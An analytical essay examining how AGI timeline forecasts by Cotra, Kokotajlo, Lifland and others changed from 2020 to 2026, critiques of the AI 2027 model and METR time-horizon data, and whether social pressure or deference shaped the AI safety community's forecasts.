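The forecast that members relied on most in 2022 was probably too late, and anyone who deferred to it ended up with a longer timeline than its own method now supports. This isn't certain, because AGI hasn't arrived and the new date comes from the old model with a better input. Whether the forecast was too late also depends on the definition used. One commenter on the EA Forum still thinks a median of about 2050 is reasonable for what Cotra actually forecast, because that would require the world economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year. AI might do most human work well before that happens.

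### Cotra changes her mind

In August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She gave it a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Stein-Perlman shared the update on the EA Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022), and a reader asked him to add the 15% chance by 2030 to the title in case people concluded that "we're ok until 2040".

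Two years earlier, she had given a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Going from 15% to 35% triples the odds, so what she had learned should have been three times as likely if transformative AI comes by then as if it doesn't. Some of the change came from new information. AI had improved faster on several tests than forecasters had predicted, and she found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computing in 2020 as she had assumed.

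But the first reason Cotra listed was a change in her view of what AI would need to be able to do. She had pictured an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She credited this and related points to conversations with colleagues, including Kokotajlo. She understood the argument and explained it to her readers, so this wasn't deference. Still, someone who heard 2040 from Cotra and an earlier date from Kokotajlo was not hearing two independent opinions.

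Cotra also suspected that social influences were pulling her in both directions. A large revision would make her old view look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to update slowly. But most of her friends had a gut feeling that AGI was near, and for two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short. She thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have said the opposite. She didn't know how much to correct for these influences.

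A reader of Cotra's update noticed that she, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the forecasters on Metaculus argued about timelines in very different ways but tended to arrive at similar years. He found the arguments on all sides weak and thought everyone could easily be wrong at once. Agreement between different methods is less reassuring if people know each other's answers before they choose their assumptions, as Cotra's readers certainly did.

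### Two forecasters, year by year

Kokotajlo and Lifland have reconstructed their past median forecasts in unusual detail. The dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half they announced in April 2026. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

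| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
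| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's early entries are rough, because the figure for early 2020 is a guess based on the 40% chance he gave by 2040, and his November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Still, his median apparently fell by about twenty years in 2020. Cotra's report, with its median around 2050, appeared that September, so he was moving away from the most prominent forecast at the time. His next large change, from 2029 to 2027, came when he joined OpenAI. He may have seen unpublished results or absorbed his colleagues' opinions, but the record doesn't give a reason.

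Lifland's history is more useful for studying deference because he started with long timelines and recorded why he changed his mind. In 2021, he thought that people interested in AI safety were selected for short timelines, and he discounted their views accordingly. His median then fell by 29 years in four years:

- It fell by ten years in 2022, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two tests, MATH and MMLU.
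- It fell by twelve more by January 2024. He has forgotten exactly why, but he thinks it was probably faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps further thought about Cotra's update.
- It fell by three in mid-2024, at least in part, he thinks, because he was "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".
- It fell by four between then and April 2025, mostly because of his own modelling and AI systems' scores on research engineering tasks.

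So he attributes at most three of the 29 years to the influence of people around him. The true figure could be higher, since people are poor judges of what has influenced them and he remembers least about the largest change. But even in Lifland's account, which is frank about social influence, surprising test results played a much bigger role.

### How the AI 2027 model reaches a date

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team didn't think there were good scenarios that followed events all the way through. The story came with research supplements, including a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

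The simpler version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizons. An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic estimated a month and a half. They gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They then added some months for the AI to become cheap, and shortened the total because AI would increasingly help with the research. They ran the model many times with different inputs to get a distribution of dates.

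Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 working hours, or ten doublings from 15 minutes. At a steady pace, these take 45 months. On the superexponential curve they take 29. Lifland's threshold is eighty times higher and needs about six more doublings, yet on the same curve they add less than eight months. (These figures leave out the speed-up from AI doing research.)

The authors' preferred version, "benchmarks and gaps", begins with a guess at when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then adds the time AI would need to handle longer projects and overcome other obstacles, such as working without clear feedback. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something.

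Kokotajlo has explained that the team set the scenario in 2027 because that was his median when they began writing, not because of this model. He had based that median on arguments about training AI agents and an early, crude version of benchmarks and gaps. The later modelling helped push his median to 2028, but the team left the story as it was because moving it by a year would have taken a lot of work and changed little of substance. Most readers couldn't have known this, though a footnote gave his new median.

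### titotal's critique

Two months after the release, titotal (2025), a computational physicist working in his spare time, criticized the code in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. If each doubling takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, however low it starts, and passes any threshold. When a Reddit user started the model at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved out to 2035.

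He also fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points and found that they matched the past about equally well, so he couldn't tell from the data which was right. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. With different but plausible-sounding reasons for ignoring certain points, he could get a superhuman coder within a year, in ten years or never.

The write-up of the preferred version showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the code used dates that the forecasters had picked themselves instead of the curve. The team had also shared a graph as *AI 2027*'s prediction, but the model had not produced it.

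Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised corrections, including to the graph, but they rejected his main conclusion. They thought that forecasters have to estimate things they have no data on, and that intuitive adjustments to a fitted curve are legitimate. They admitted that their superexponential curve was fairly arbitrary, but defended the idea behind it, that getting from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier for an AI than getting from one-day to ten-day tasks. They said theirs was still the best timelines model available and invited others to do better. titotal declined to offer an alternative because he thought it would be just as shaky.

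The dispute is partly about what such a model is for. If it is meant to derive a date from data, titotal is right that it fails, because the choice of curve largely determines the date. It may instead be meant to show what its authors' assumptions imply, in which case the curve is one of those assumptions and readers can reject it. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the substance of the critique but thought titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. The model's authors had not been clear enough about which kind of model they were offering, as Lifland partly conceded.

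They first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would. By July, his median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, which he attributed partly to corrections to the model.

### Who checked the model

Hundreds of people commented on *AI 2027* before it came out, and nearly a million visited the website in the first few weeks. Yet Lifland says almost none of the early reviewers looked at the timelines write-up, which had taken about 5% as much effort as the scenario. The team asked a few outside forecasters to review it, mainly to get their estimates of the inputs, and none of them raised titotal's objections. *The practical value of flawed models* describes exploring the code after the release, finding the superexponential curve suspicious enough to set its probability to roughly zero, but missing most of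 the other problems.

This is evidence of a limited kind of deference. People who cited the model as a reason for short timelines were mostly trusting its authors, and some probably mistook the number of reviewers for the number of people who had checked the calculation. One LessWrong commenter wrote that he had never put much stock in the technical analysis but had updated because these particular forecasters had these intuitions. That is reasonable when forecasters have a good record, and it is how TsviBT wants people to defer.

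The delay is less damning than it sounds. The most thorough criticism of a scientific paper also often comes after publication, and reviewers rarely run the code. The authors had published their code, so a stranger could find the errors in two months. A community that punished doubts about short timelines would also have had little reason to pay him for finding the errors.

### Later, then sooner

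Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to December 2030 in the year to January 2026. He said the argument behind benchmarks and gaps had persuaded him, although he suspected that a slowdown in the returns from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) had already shaped his intuitions. In August he also credited a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and by November he thought events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project complained that several had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, or had mistaken Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's.

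In April 2026, both forecasters reversed direction and shortened their timelines. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mainly concerns the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

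Their reasons were mostly about new AI models. After METR revised its measurements and added recent systems, the time horizon appeared to be doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. It rested on his judgement of a product anyone could try, not on a measurement. They also gave a little weight to the opinions of researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner, while noting that many other researchers did not.

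In August the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly and added two ways to forecast the Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that both gave almost the same date as the method based on time horizons. However, the same people chose the inputs to all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen results from a simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

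The group also announced that its forecasts now assumed AI would advance as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this. Excluding slowdowns should make the forecast dates earlier, so the new assumption may explain part of any difference between the old and new medians. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which followed METR's report on Anthropic, rests on the same assumption.

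### Did people follow the leaders?

The changes in forecasts from 2020 to 2023 look more like responses to shared evidence than copying. Copying should make followers move soon after the leaders even without news, whereas shared evidence should move outsiders too. By August 2022, Cotra and Lifland had each shortened their timelines by about ten years, while the forecasts of AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys had hardly changed since 2016. After ChatGPT, the researchers' median fell by more than a decade in one survey. Matthew Barnett, who had bet against short timelines, conceded early in 2023. Events settle a bet, not the beliefs of one's friends, so his concession is hard to attribute to copying. The community's forecasters moved first and outsiders then moved the same way, which fits the forecasters having noticed something real. Some copying within the community is still possible,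 because Kokotajlo's forecast had reached 2030 before the others began to shorten theirs, and they knew him.

The later reversals are a better test of whether other forecasters follow the leaders, because the leaders changed direction. On Metaculus, the medians for general AI moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. Over the same period, Kokotajlo's median went from the end of 2029 to December 2030 and then back to about mid-2029. If Metaculus users had simply followed him, their medians would have ended roughly where they began or slightly earlier. They may have followed him when his median moved later and been slow to follow it back, but Metaculus medians from only two dates can't show whether this happened.

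A median forecast can also move later without anyone changing their mind. Someone who always thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI will arrive in the next year has a median about six and a half years away. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later, her median is still about six and a half years away, so she names a later year. This could explain part of the movement on Metaculus and part of Kokotajlo's in 2025.

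The Metaculus medians also fit poorly with the shared-evidence explanation. The METR time horizons that led Kokotajlo and Lifland to shorten their timelines in April were public. If those results were as informative as the two men thought, Metaculus users should have shortened their timelines too. Either those users gave the results less weight or something else outweighed them.

There are good reasons to be cautious about METR's results. The people who supplied the human times were not top experts and hadn't seen the tasks before, so an expert who knew the tasks might have been much faster. The tasks are well specified, and many have clear tests of success, unlike most research. Other kinds of work, such as writing or graphic design, would give very different curves. The AI Futures Project itself lists as a "huge" weakness that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated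 Coder, or whether any finite one would. But these problems don't make the trend a product of social influence. People who don't trust Kokotajlo's opinion can look at METR's measurements, which showed faster progress before he shortened his forecast.

Redwood Research's forecasts moved in both directions as new measurements came in. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) calculated that if time horizons doubled every 170 days, AI would take about four years to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) said that AI progress in 2026, previously expected to be a little slower than in 2025, would probably be a good deal faster because systems had become so useful for large programming jobs. Redwood and the AI Futures Project talk to each other, however, so their forecasts are not fully independent.

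These forecasters admit to deferring to one another, and in one case the effect can be calculated. In August 2026, Kokotajlo thought AI was making programmers twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would correspond to making them twenty times as fast. In his simple model, the quantity that doubles is the speedup minus one, which has to grow from 1 to 19, or about four and a quarter doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months. He used five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who felt it was longer. That lengthened the wait from about 15 months to about 21, so deference made his forecast about six months later.

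Readers use the published medians as reference points for their own views. One commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* at LessWrong first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking his own numbers more carefully, he found that he was close to Lifland, and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. A newcomer with no numbers to check might stop at the first answer. No one has published a similar series of forecasts for ordinary members of the community, although the claim of herding is mainly about them.

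### How the forecasts have scored

Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten judges that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right. The exceptions Alexander mentions include a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come and two events that came earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he helped write *AI 2027*. But Kokotajlo's post is public, so readers can check it, and the two dated errors don't suggest that he was predicting everything too soon.

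Progress has so far been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* calculated that, at the pace seen so far, the scenario's takeoff to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The April update put that pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's, and the estimate rose to between 70% and 90% in August. At 75%, each month of the story takes about forty days, and an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

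The AI Futures Project is grading its own predictions, and some of the increase reflects changes in how it grades them. In August, it dropped older predictions from the calculation, including those for tests in mid-2025. It also acknowledged clear misses. AI was much less prominent in public opinion polls than the scenario had predicted, and China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort. Measuring progress as a single speed also only makes sense if events are following the scenario's path. If AI keeps improving at coding but stalls at choosing what to research, the scenario could be 80% on schedule until the stall and wrong after it.

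Long-timeline forecasts have fared worse over the same years. In 2023 Ege Erdil described a future in which individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year after ten years. OpenAI earned $4 billion in 2024 and would pass Erdil's figure in 2026 if its revenue tripled each year, as is usual in the industry. The specialists and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies also underestimated progress on most of the tests that have since been scored. *AI 2027* has overestimated the pace of progress, but its scenario was already faster than its authors' own median forecasts when it was published. In April 2025 Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. At 75% of the scenario's pace, one would arrive more than two years earlier.

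## First-hand reports of pressure to hold short or long timelines

Published forecasts show how a few well-known people changed their minds, but not the forecasts people kept to themselves or the applications they didn't send because they expected to be out of place. The evidence for these comes mostly from what people in and around the community have written about their own experience, usually on forums. Some say the community makes it uncomfortable to expect AGI late, and others say respectable opinion makes it uncomfortable to expect it early. Most of them inferred something much larger from a small event, such as a tense conversation or an editor's refusal to change a sentence.

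### One objection and its reception

Shortly after *AI 2027* came out, a LessWrong writer published *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*. METR had found that the length of task AI systems could complete was doubling about every seven months, and he thought people were wrongly using its graph to justify predictions of AGI before 2030. METR's extrapolation had AI reaching month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. He thought an important new idea takes a person at least a month and perhaps as long as a PhD, so he expected human-level AI in the 2030s. METR's rate supports his estimate, since getting from one month to a four-year PhD would take five or six more doublings, or a little over three years, which gives a date between early 2032 and mid-2034.

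He also thought it was circular to argue that AGI will arrive sooner because AI will speed up AI research. In his view, the research it speeds up is quick trial and error on current methods. That helps only if such work leads to AGI, which he doubted.

He was surprised to be the only one making this point and said it raised questions about how the group reasons, though his only evidence was that he hadn't seen similar posts. The replies were blunt but mostly about the evidence. Two *AI 2027* authors told him their forecast didn't rest mainly on METR's graph, because they had nearly finished the scenario before METR published it. One added that the graph had slightly relieved him, since it pointed to later dates than his own. Other readers asked why he distrusted METR's data but cited interest rates as a sign that AGI was far off, and he conceded that neither was reliable.

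One commenter described something closer to pressure. He thought more people shared the writer's doubts but found it very hard to change the group's mind. In his own long conversations about the weaknesses of AI models, he had struggled to talk people out of believing that AGI was coming. He wrote that the subject had become a bit like politics, and that it is hard for people to stay calm when they think AGI may come in two years and probably kill everyone. He didn't think anyone intended this, and he didn't claim to know which side was right.

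He saw people who wouldn't change their minds, and attributed this to fear that spreads through the community and amplifies itself. That explanation goes well beyond what he saw, because someone who has studied the question for years and finds an objection weak would be just as hard to persuade. Cotra's 2022 account is better evidence about the direction of the pressure, because she compared how often people told her that her timelines were too long with how often they said too short. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, says people have told her she isn't alarmed enough.

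In 2026, the writer added a note to the top of his post: "It looks like I was wrong!" He seems to have been responding to evidence rather than pressure from the group, since he had told a commenter in 2025 that he would change his mind if METR's results held up. One of the paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after publication. That is a doubling every three and a half months, twice as fast as the trend the writer had been arguing about.

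He had felt alone with a median timeline in the 2030s. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *AI Timelines and Human Psychology (with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse)*, Hastings-Woodhouse, who had written up the arguments on both sides, guessed that any timeline over ten years now counts as long.

### Critics of the graph

Others published similar arguments. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an Epoch AI article that also ran on the EA Forum, asked why AI hadn't taken over jobs like writing emails if it could handle tasks that take an hour. *Against the METR graph*, an essay by Witkin, argued that METR's test was too badly designed for the influence it had. An edited version ran in Transformer, a publication about AI that many people in the community read. Even the METR author who reported the sixfold growth complained that many people overstate the measurements' precision and draw conclusions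 the evidence doesn't fully support, although he still believes the core results.

A post from December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, complains about how readers reward fast reactions. On the day METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, two popular safety researchers announced massive changes to their timelines, and within six hours they had over 200 likes. The post points out that AI had spent 2025 advancing through tasks that take a person between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 of those. An AI system that really succeeds at half of such tasks would score anywhere from 4 to 10 out of 14 by luck alone. (METR fits its curve to all its tasks, so its estimate doesn't depend on these 14 alone.)

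The likes are a small reward for changing one's mind quickly and in public. Showing that the audience favours short timelines would also require counting the likes for researchers who said the result had *not* moved them. Sceptics can be popular too. titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model found a large audience, and the people it criticised paid titotal $500.

### How believers explain disagreement

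One EA Forum writer, who has dealt with people in AI safety for several years, says that effective altruists who expect AGI soon tend to assume that anyone who disagrees hasn't engaged with the arguments, reasons badly, is evil, or is frightened and trying to cope. If this is common, people may discuss a dissenter's psychology instead of her reasons. The writer admits that the post rests on "vibes" and quotes nobody who holds these assumptions.

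The post gives selection as the main cause. People who feel the urgency join the field, become senior and set its research agenda. They then fund work that fits their outlook, and newcomers adopt that outlook. Much of this could happen without anyone applying pressure. Funders would be penalizing long timelines if they rejected good proposals for assuming a late date, but the writer gives no example of this.

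A reader who had recently started exploring AI safety said much of this matched their first impressions. Another objected that people at a conference on safe and ethical AI that February spoke about AGI far more cautiously, and also worried about inequality, pandemics and war. The writer agreed and limited the claim to effective altruists. Both the newcomer and the writer asked people who had voted to disagree with the post to explain why, but only the conference-goer argued against it in the comments.

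Newcomers may also hear one side because of who teaches them. Another post on the EA Forum, first drafted in December 2022, says that many people who run outreach programmes aren't AI experts. They do the work because they believe AI safety is important, sometimes without having met strong counterarguments. Since their job is to help participants contribute, they have less reason to check whether the case they present is solid. Participants could therefore end up with the same timeline even if every organiser welcomed disagreement.

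The harshest description of the community comes from an EA Forum writer who predicted in April 2025 that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. He gave over a dozen reasons, including AI's poor results on simple puzzles and the lack of any clear effect on productivity. He also cited the community itself, which looked to him like a group of people telling each other smaller and smaller numbers. He called it insular, closed to even gentle criticism and "intolerant of disagreement".

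He describes no incident, but the discussion under his post offers a little evidence about the accusation. One reader pressed him on his claim that AI progress was slower than Moore's law (the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), and he withdrew the comparison. Another, who shared his scepticism, offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. A third called one of his claims "somewhat disingenuous", and he objected to the hostility. The third reader's criticism had some basis, because the author had listed scores of zero for seven AI models and cited a blog post that contained only two of them.

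He got one harsh word, a correction he needed and a good deal of serious argument, which isn't what intolerance usually looks like. But readers can't tell from the discussion how many people had similar doubts and decided not to post them, and the people most easily put off by a word like "disingenuous" are the least likely to have posted.

### Editors, employers and money

Losing a salary matters more than having an unpleasant afternoon on a forum. In the 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people have a financial incentive to say AGI is near, because short timelines attract funding. If she is right, the public will hear more about short timelines than the evidence justifies, even if nobody lies. The optimistic stock analysts described earlier had better careers than equally accurate colleagues,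 so this kind of incentive can work, but that doesn't establish that it has worked in AI safety.

A commenter gave a more concrete example in 2023, responding to a sceptical essay on AI risk by the forecaster Nuño Sempere. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, had asked him to review its guide to software engineering. One sentence said many experts *now* thought that current machine learning methods could plausibly produce transformative AI. He objected that "now" implied a growing number and asked for evidence. According to him, one of the main people behind Anthropic answered that the number was "increasing meaningfully" and that they didn't want to lose such an important point just because it was hard to measure. The sentence stayed in the guide unchanged and without a source.

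The guide's author pointed out that the commenter had himself written at the time that the person from Anthropic was probably right (though the commenter had added that 80,000 Hours shouldn't take such claims on trust). The author said he had also spoken to many other people in the field. He considered "many experts" too weak a claim to need much support, but accepted that he should probably have added a footnote. He was worried about selection for short timelines in the community and planned to write about it. Another commenter noted that surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2019 and 2022 had all given a median of around 2060, whereas the community seemed to have moved a lot. The author replied that the community's shift was within the surveys' margin of error.

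This exchange is better evidence than most of these stories because both sides described it. A guide that readers use to choose careers relied on a well-placed person's word instead of data. This is deference, and it favoured the view that AGI might come from existing methods. But nobody punished the critic, whose opinion 80,000 Hours had asked for. The worst that happened to him was that the author closed his comment thread without replying further. The person from Anthropic may well have been right, since the researchers' median forecast moved 12 years earlier in the next survey.

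After three people left one organisation for a new start-up, casebash wrote on the EA Forum, in *casebash's Shortform*, that organisations needed to be "more careful about who they hire" as forecasting and evaluation researchers. The start-up appears to have been Mechanize, which former Epoch AI staff founded to automate human work. casebash objected to their leaving to build AI, which he called a "massive burning of the commons", and didn't mention their timelines.

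Even so, an employer who followed his advice might hire fewer people with long timelines. The people associated with Epoch and Mechanize tend to believe that AGI is decades away, that alignment will probably go well, and that overregulation is a danger. An employer who wanted to avoid future start-up founders might treat any of these views as a warning sign. If applicants with long timelines were then rejected more often, nobody could tell from the hiring record alone whether the employer objected to their timelines, their optimism about alignment, or the chance that they would leave to found a start-up.

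### Epoch AI as a counterexample

Epoch is evidence against the claim that long timelines ruin careers in this field. Ege Erdil, whose median is 2045, was a researcher there before he co-founded Mechanize, and Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, has given Epoch grants. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu explained their views in a three-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. On the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, Hastings-Woodhouse and the host gave a fair hearing to an argument by Epoch researchers that brilliant minds may matter less to discovery than people think. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that it depends on society being ready for it.

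Some LessWrong readers are much less friendly. One found it hard to respect an organisation connected with safety that was "so obviously wrong" about its own subject. Another wrote that Epoch was no longer a safety organisation, if it ever had been, and suspected its staff of talking themselves into long timelines so that they could work on exciting technology. A third used to like the posts of Matthew Barnett, who has written the most in public about these ideas, but had come to find them confusing and read fewer. This reader still thought Epoch had done some great research.

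They were responding to a writer who admired Epoch for having its own intellectual culture. He suspected that most people's views on AGI spread through social networks, and he thought a group with its own assumptions protects its members from pressure to defer to everyone else. He said people at Epoch don't seem to mind that many others disagree with them. This partly supports the counter-claim, since researchers with long timelines have found money and readers, but they may need an organisation of their own to be comfortable, which a lone sceptic on a team that plans for 2030 doesn't have.

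Someone in the same discussion had the opposite complaint. Years earlier, this person had told Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, that they expected AGI fairly soon, and the response had felt more like disgust than curiosity. A member of the Epoch circle disputed this, said that his own timelines had shortened a few years before, and asked for examples. The complainant cited only that one conversation and acknowledged that Epoch probably wasn't like this in many other settings. If both sets of complaints are accurate, people in each group react harshly to the view that is unusual there, as the theory of reputational herding would predict.

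The Forecasting Research Institute, whose expert panel gave a median of 2050, also competes for the community's money. In a debate over whether funders should support it, one defender argued that measuring AI progress belongs alongside technical safety and governance because the evidence can refine people's views on timelines. That argument would not persuade a funder who only wanted to hear that AGI was near. However, Epoch and the institute are both known for data that people with short timelines find useful, and a researcher who only argued for 2060 might find it harder to get a grant.

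### Reasons to keep a near date quiet

Kokotajlo thinks social pressure has mostly pushed people toward longer timelines. Around 2021 he argued on LessWrong that information cascades made the community's timelines longer than they would otherwise be. Besides his informal poll, he gave two reasons. First, the public considers short timelines weirder than long ones, so holding them carries more stigma. Second, people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so in public, or were evasive about why, because they feared their reasons could help someone build it.

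The man Kokotajlo was arguing with had also worried about cascades, but in the opposite direction. He objected to presenting Kokotajlo's view as a consensus without evidence of one, particularly since he knew of almost no solid defence of it, public or private, though he didn't call the view unreasonable. Both could be right, because if people with short timelines keep their reasons secret, outsiders hear few arguments for an early date, and insiders who hear only the date have to take it on trust. But someone who keeps quiet to avoid helping AI developers isn't yielding to social pressure, so Kokotajlo's argument mixes two different causes of silence.

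In the same exchange, Kokotajlo said that reasonable views "worthy of respect" had medians ranging from about two years away to about forty. He called people who thought AGI was more than fifty years away "pretty silly". Cotra's report, then the most thorough study of the question, gave about a 35% chance that it would take that long. A newcomer with a median of 2075 who read his comment would have learned that a leading forecaster might think her silly. The comment was mild for an internet argument, and he was equally open about the stigma against his own view.

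Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw a stronger taboo outside the community. In 2022 he argued that news about AGI spread slowly among machine learning researchers because those who changed their minds rarely told their colleagues. He thought they didn't want to sound like weird outsiders, and that colleagues might take the news as an attack on the field. He also thought most scientists weren't used to forecasting the effects of their own research. He listed ways they avoided the subject, such as arguing about whether "AGI" is the right word, or saying that AI would have huge effects "someday" without giving a year.

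In his account, the taboo covered long timelines too, and many researchers would consider it irresponsible speculation even to argue that AGI was more than 100 years away. If so, the pressure was against having any timeline at all, and saying that AGI would come "someday" in the distant future was the least embarrassing way to avoid giving one.

Bensinger was describing other people's motives from outside their profession. A commenter who worked at a large technology company gave a more mundane explanation. Colleagues were too busy with everyday technical problems to form opinions about the distant future, let alone hide them, and some sincerely couldn't imagine machine learning improving itself because getting it to do anything useful was so hard.

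AI Impacts' survey from the same year helps to decide between the two explanations. If many researchers had privately expected AGI soon but kept quiet at work, their survey answers should have shown it, since their colleagues couldn't see them. The median answer was 2059. So most researchers can't have been hiding a belief in short timelines for fear of looking strange, although a minority may have been. Bensinger's account concerns the dangers of AGI as much as its date, and researchers may have been quieter about the dangers.

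By 2026 the stigma had moved to people seen as "doomers". In Qureshi's interview *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), Sun, a journalist who talks to AI researchers off the record, says the term has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, used for the kind of pessimist people imagine would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. Sun thinks this affects how many young people choose jobs in safety over jobs making AI more capable. She thinks technical safety research has suffered less than journalism or policy, partly because respected pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI.

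The label is a penalty for caution rather than for predicting any particular date for AGI. Nearly all the researchers Sun interviewed had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old, and the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect AI to cause mass job displacement within a few years. She says the high-status thing to do is found a company like Mechanize that promises to replace all human labour. An ambitious graduate in San Francisco can therefore say without embarrassment that AGI is three years away, as long as they sound excited about it. The label could give someone who wants to work on safety a reason to stop worrying about AI while still holding a short timeline.

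Sun gives no figures for how many people the label puts off. Safety fellowships that reject 97% of applicants don't seem short of candidates, although the label could still deter some of the best ones.

### An ethnography of the field

Researchers from outside the community have also studied it. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, ask how the community sustains itself. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods for producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online community-building (including forums and career advice), AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

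They mainly argue that community-building and the production of knowledge reinforce each other. Their example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. She chooses a career based on what she reads there, and later builds language models at a technology company while reading the forums' safety papers in her spare time. At each step, the people who teach her about AI risk also help her decide what to do with her life. The 80,000 Hours guide fits this description well because it combined career advice with a claim about what experts believe.

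At a Stanford workshop, Ahmed described the AI safety community as having its own terminology, source texts and knowledge claims. She argued that the overlap in ideology had helped the field grow and spread information effectively, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Most academic disciplines could be described in the same way. Physicists, for example, have their own vocabulary and textbooks, and students learn physics from the people who later hire them. The important question for timelines is whether people outside the community can check its claims.

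*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the confidence interval allows for a true rate of independent checks as high as 28%. When few people check results, readers have to rely more on the author's reputation, and AGI forecasts are even harder to check than alignment papers.

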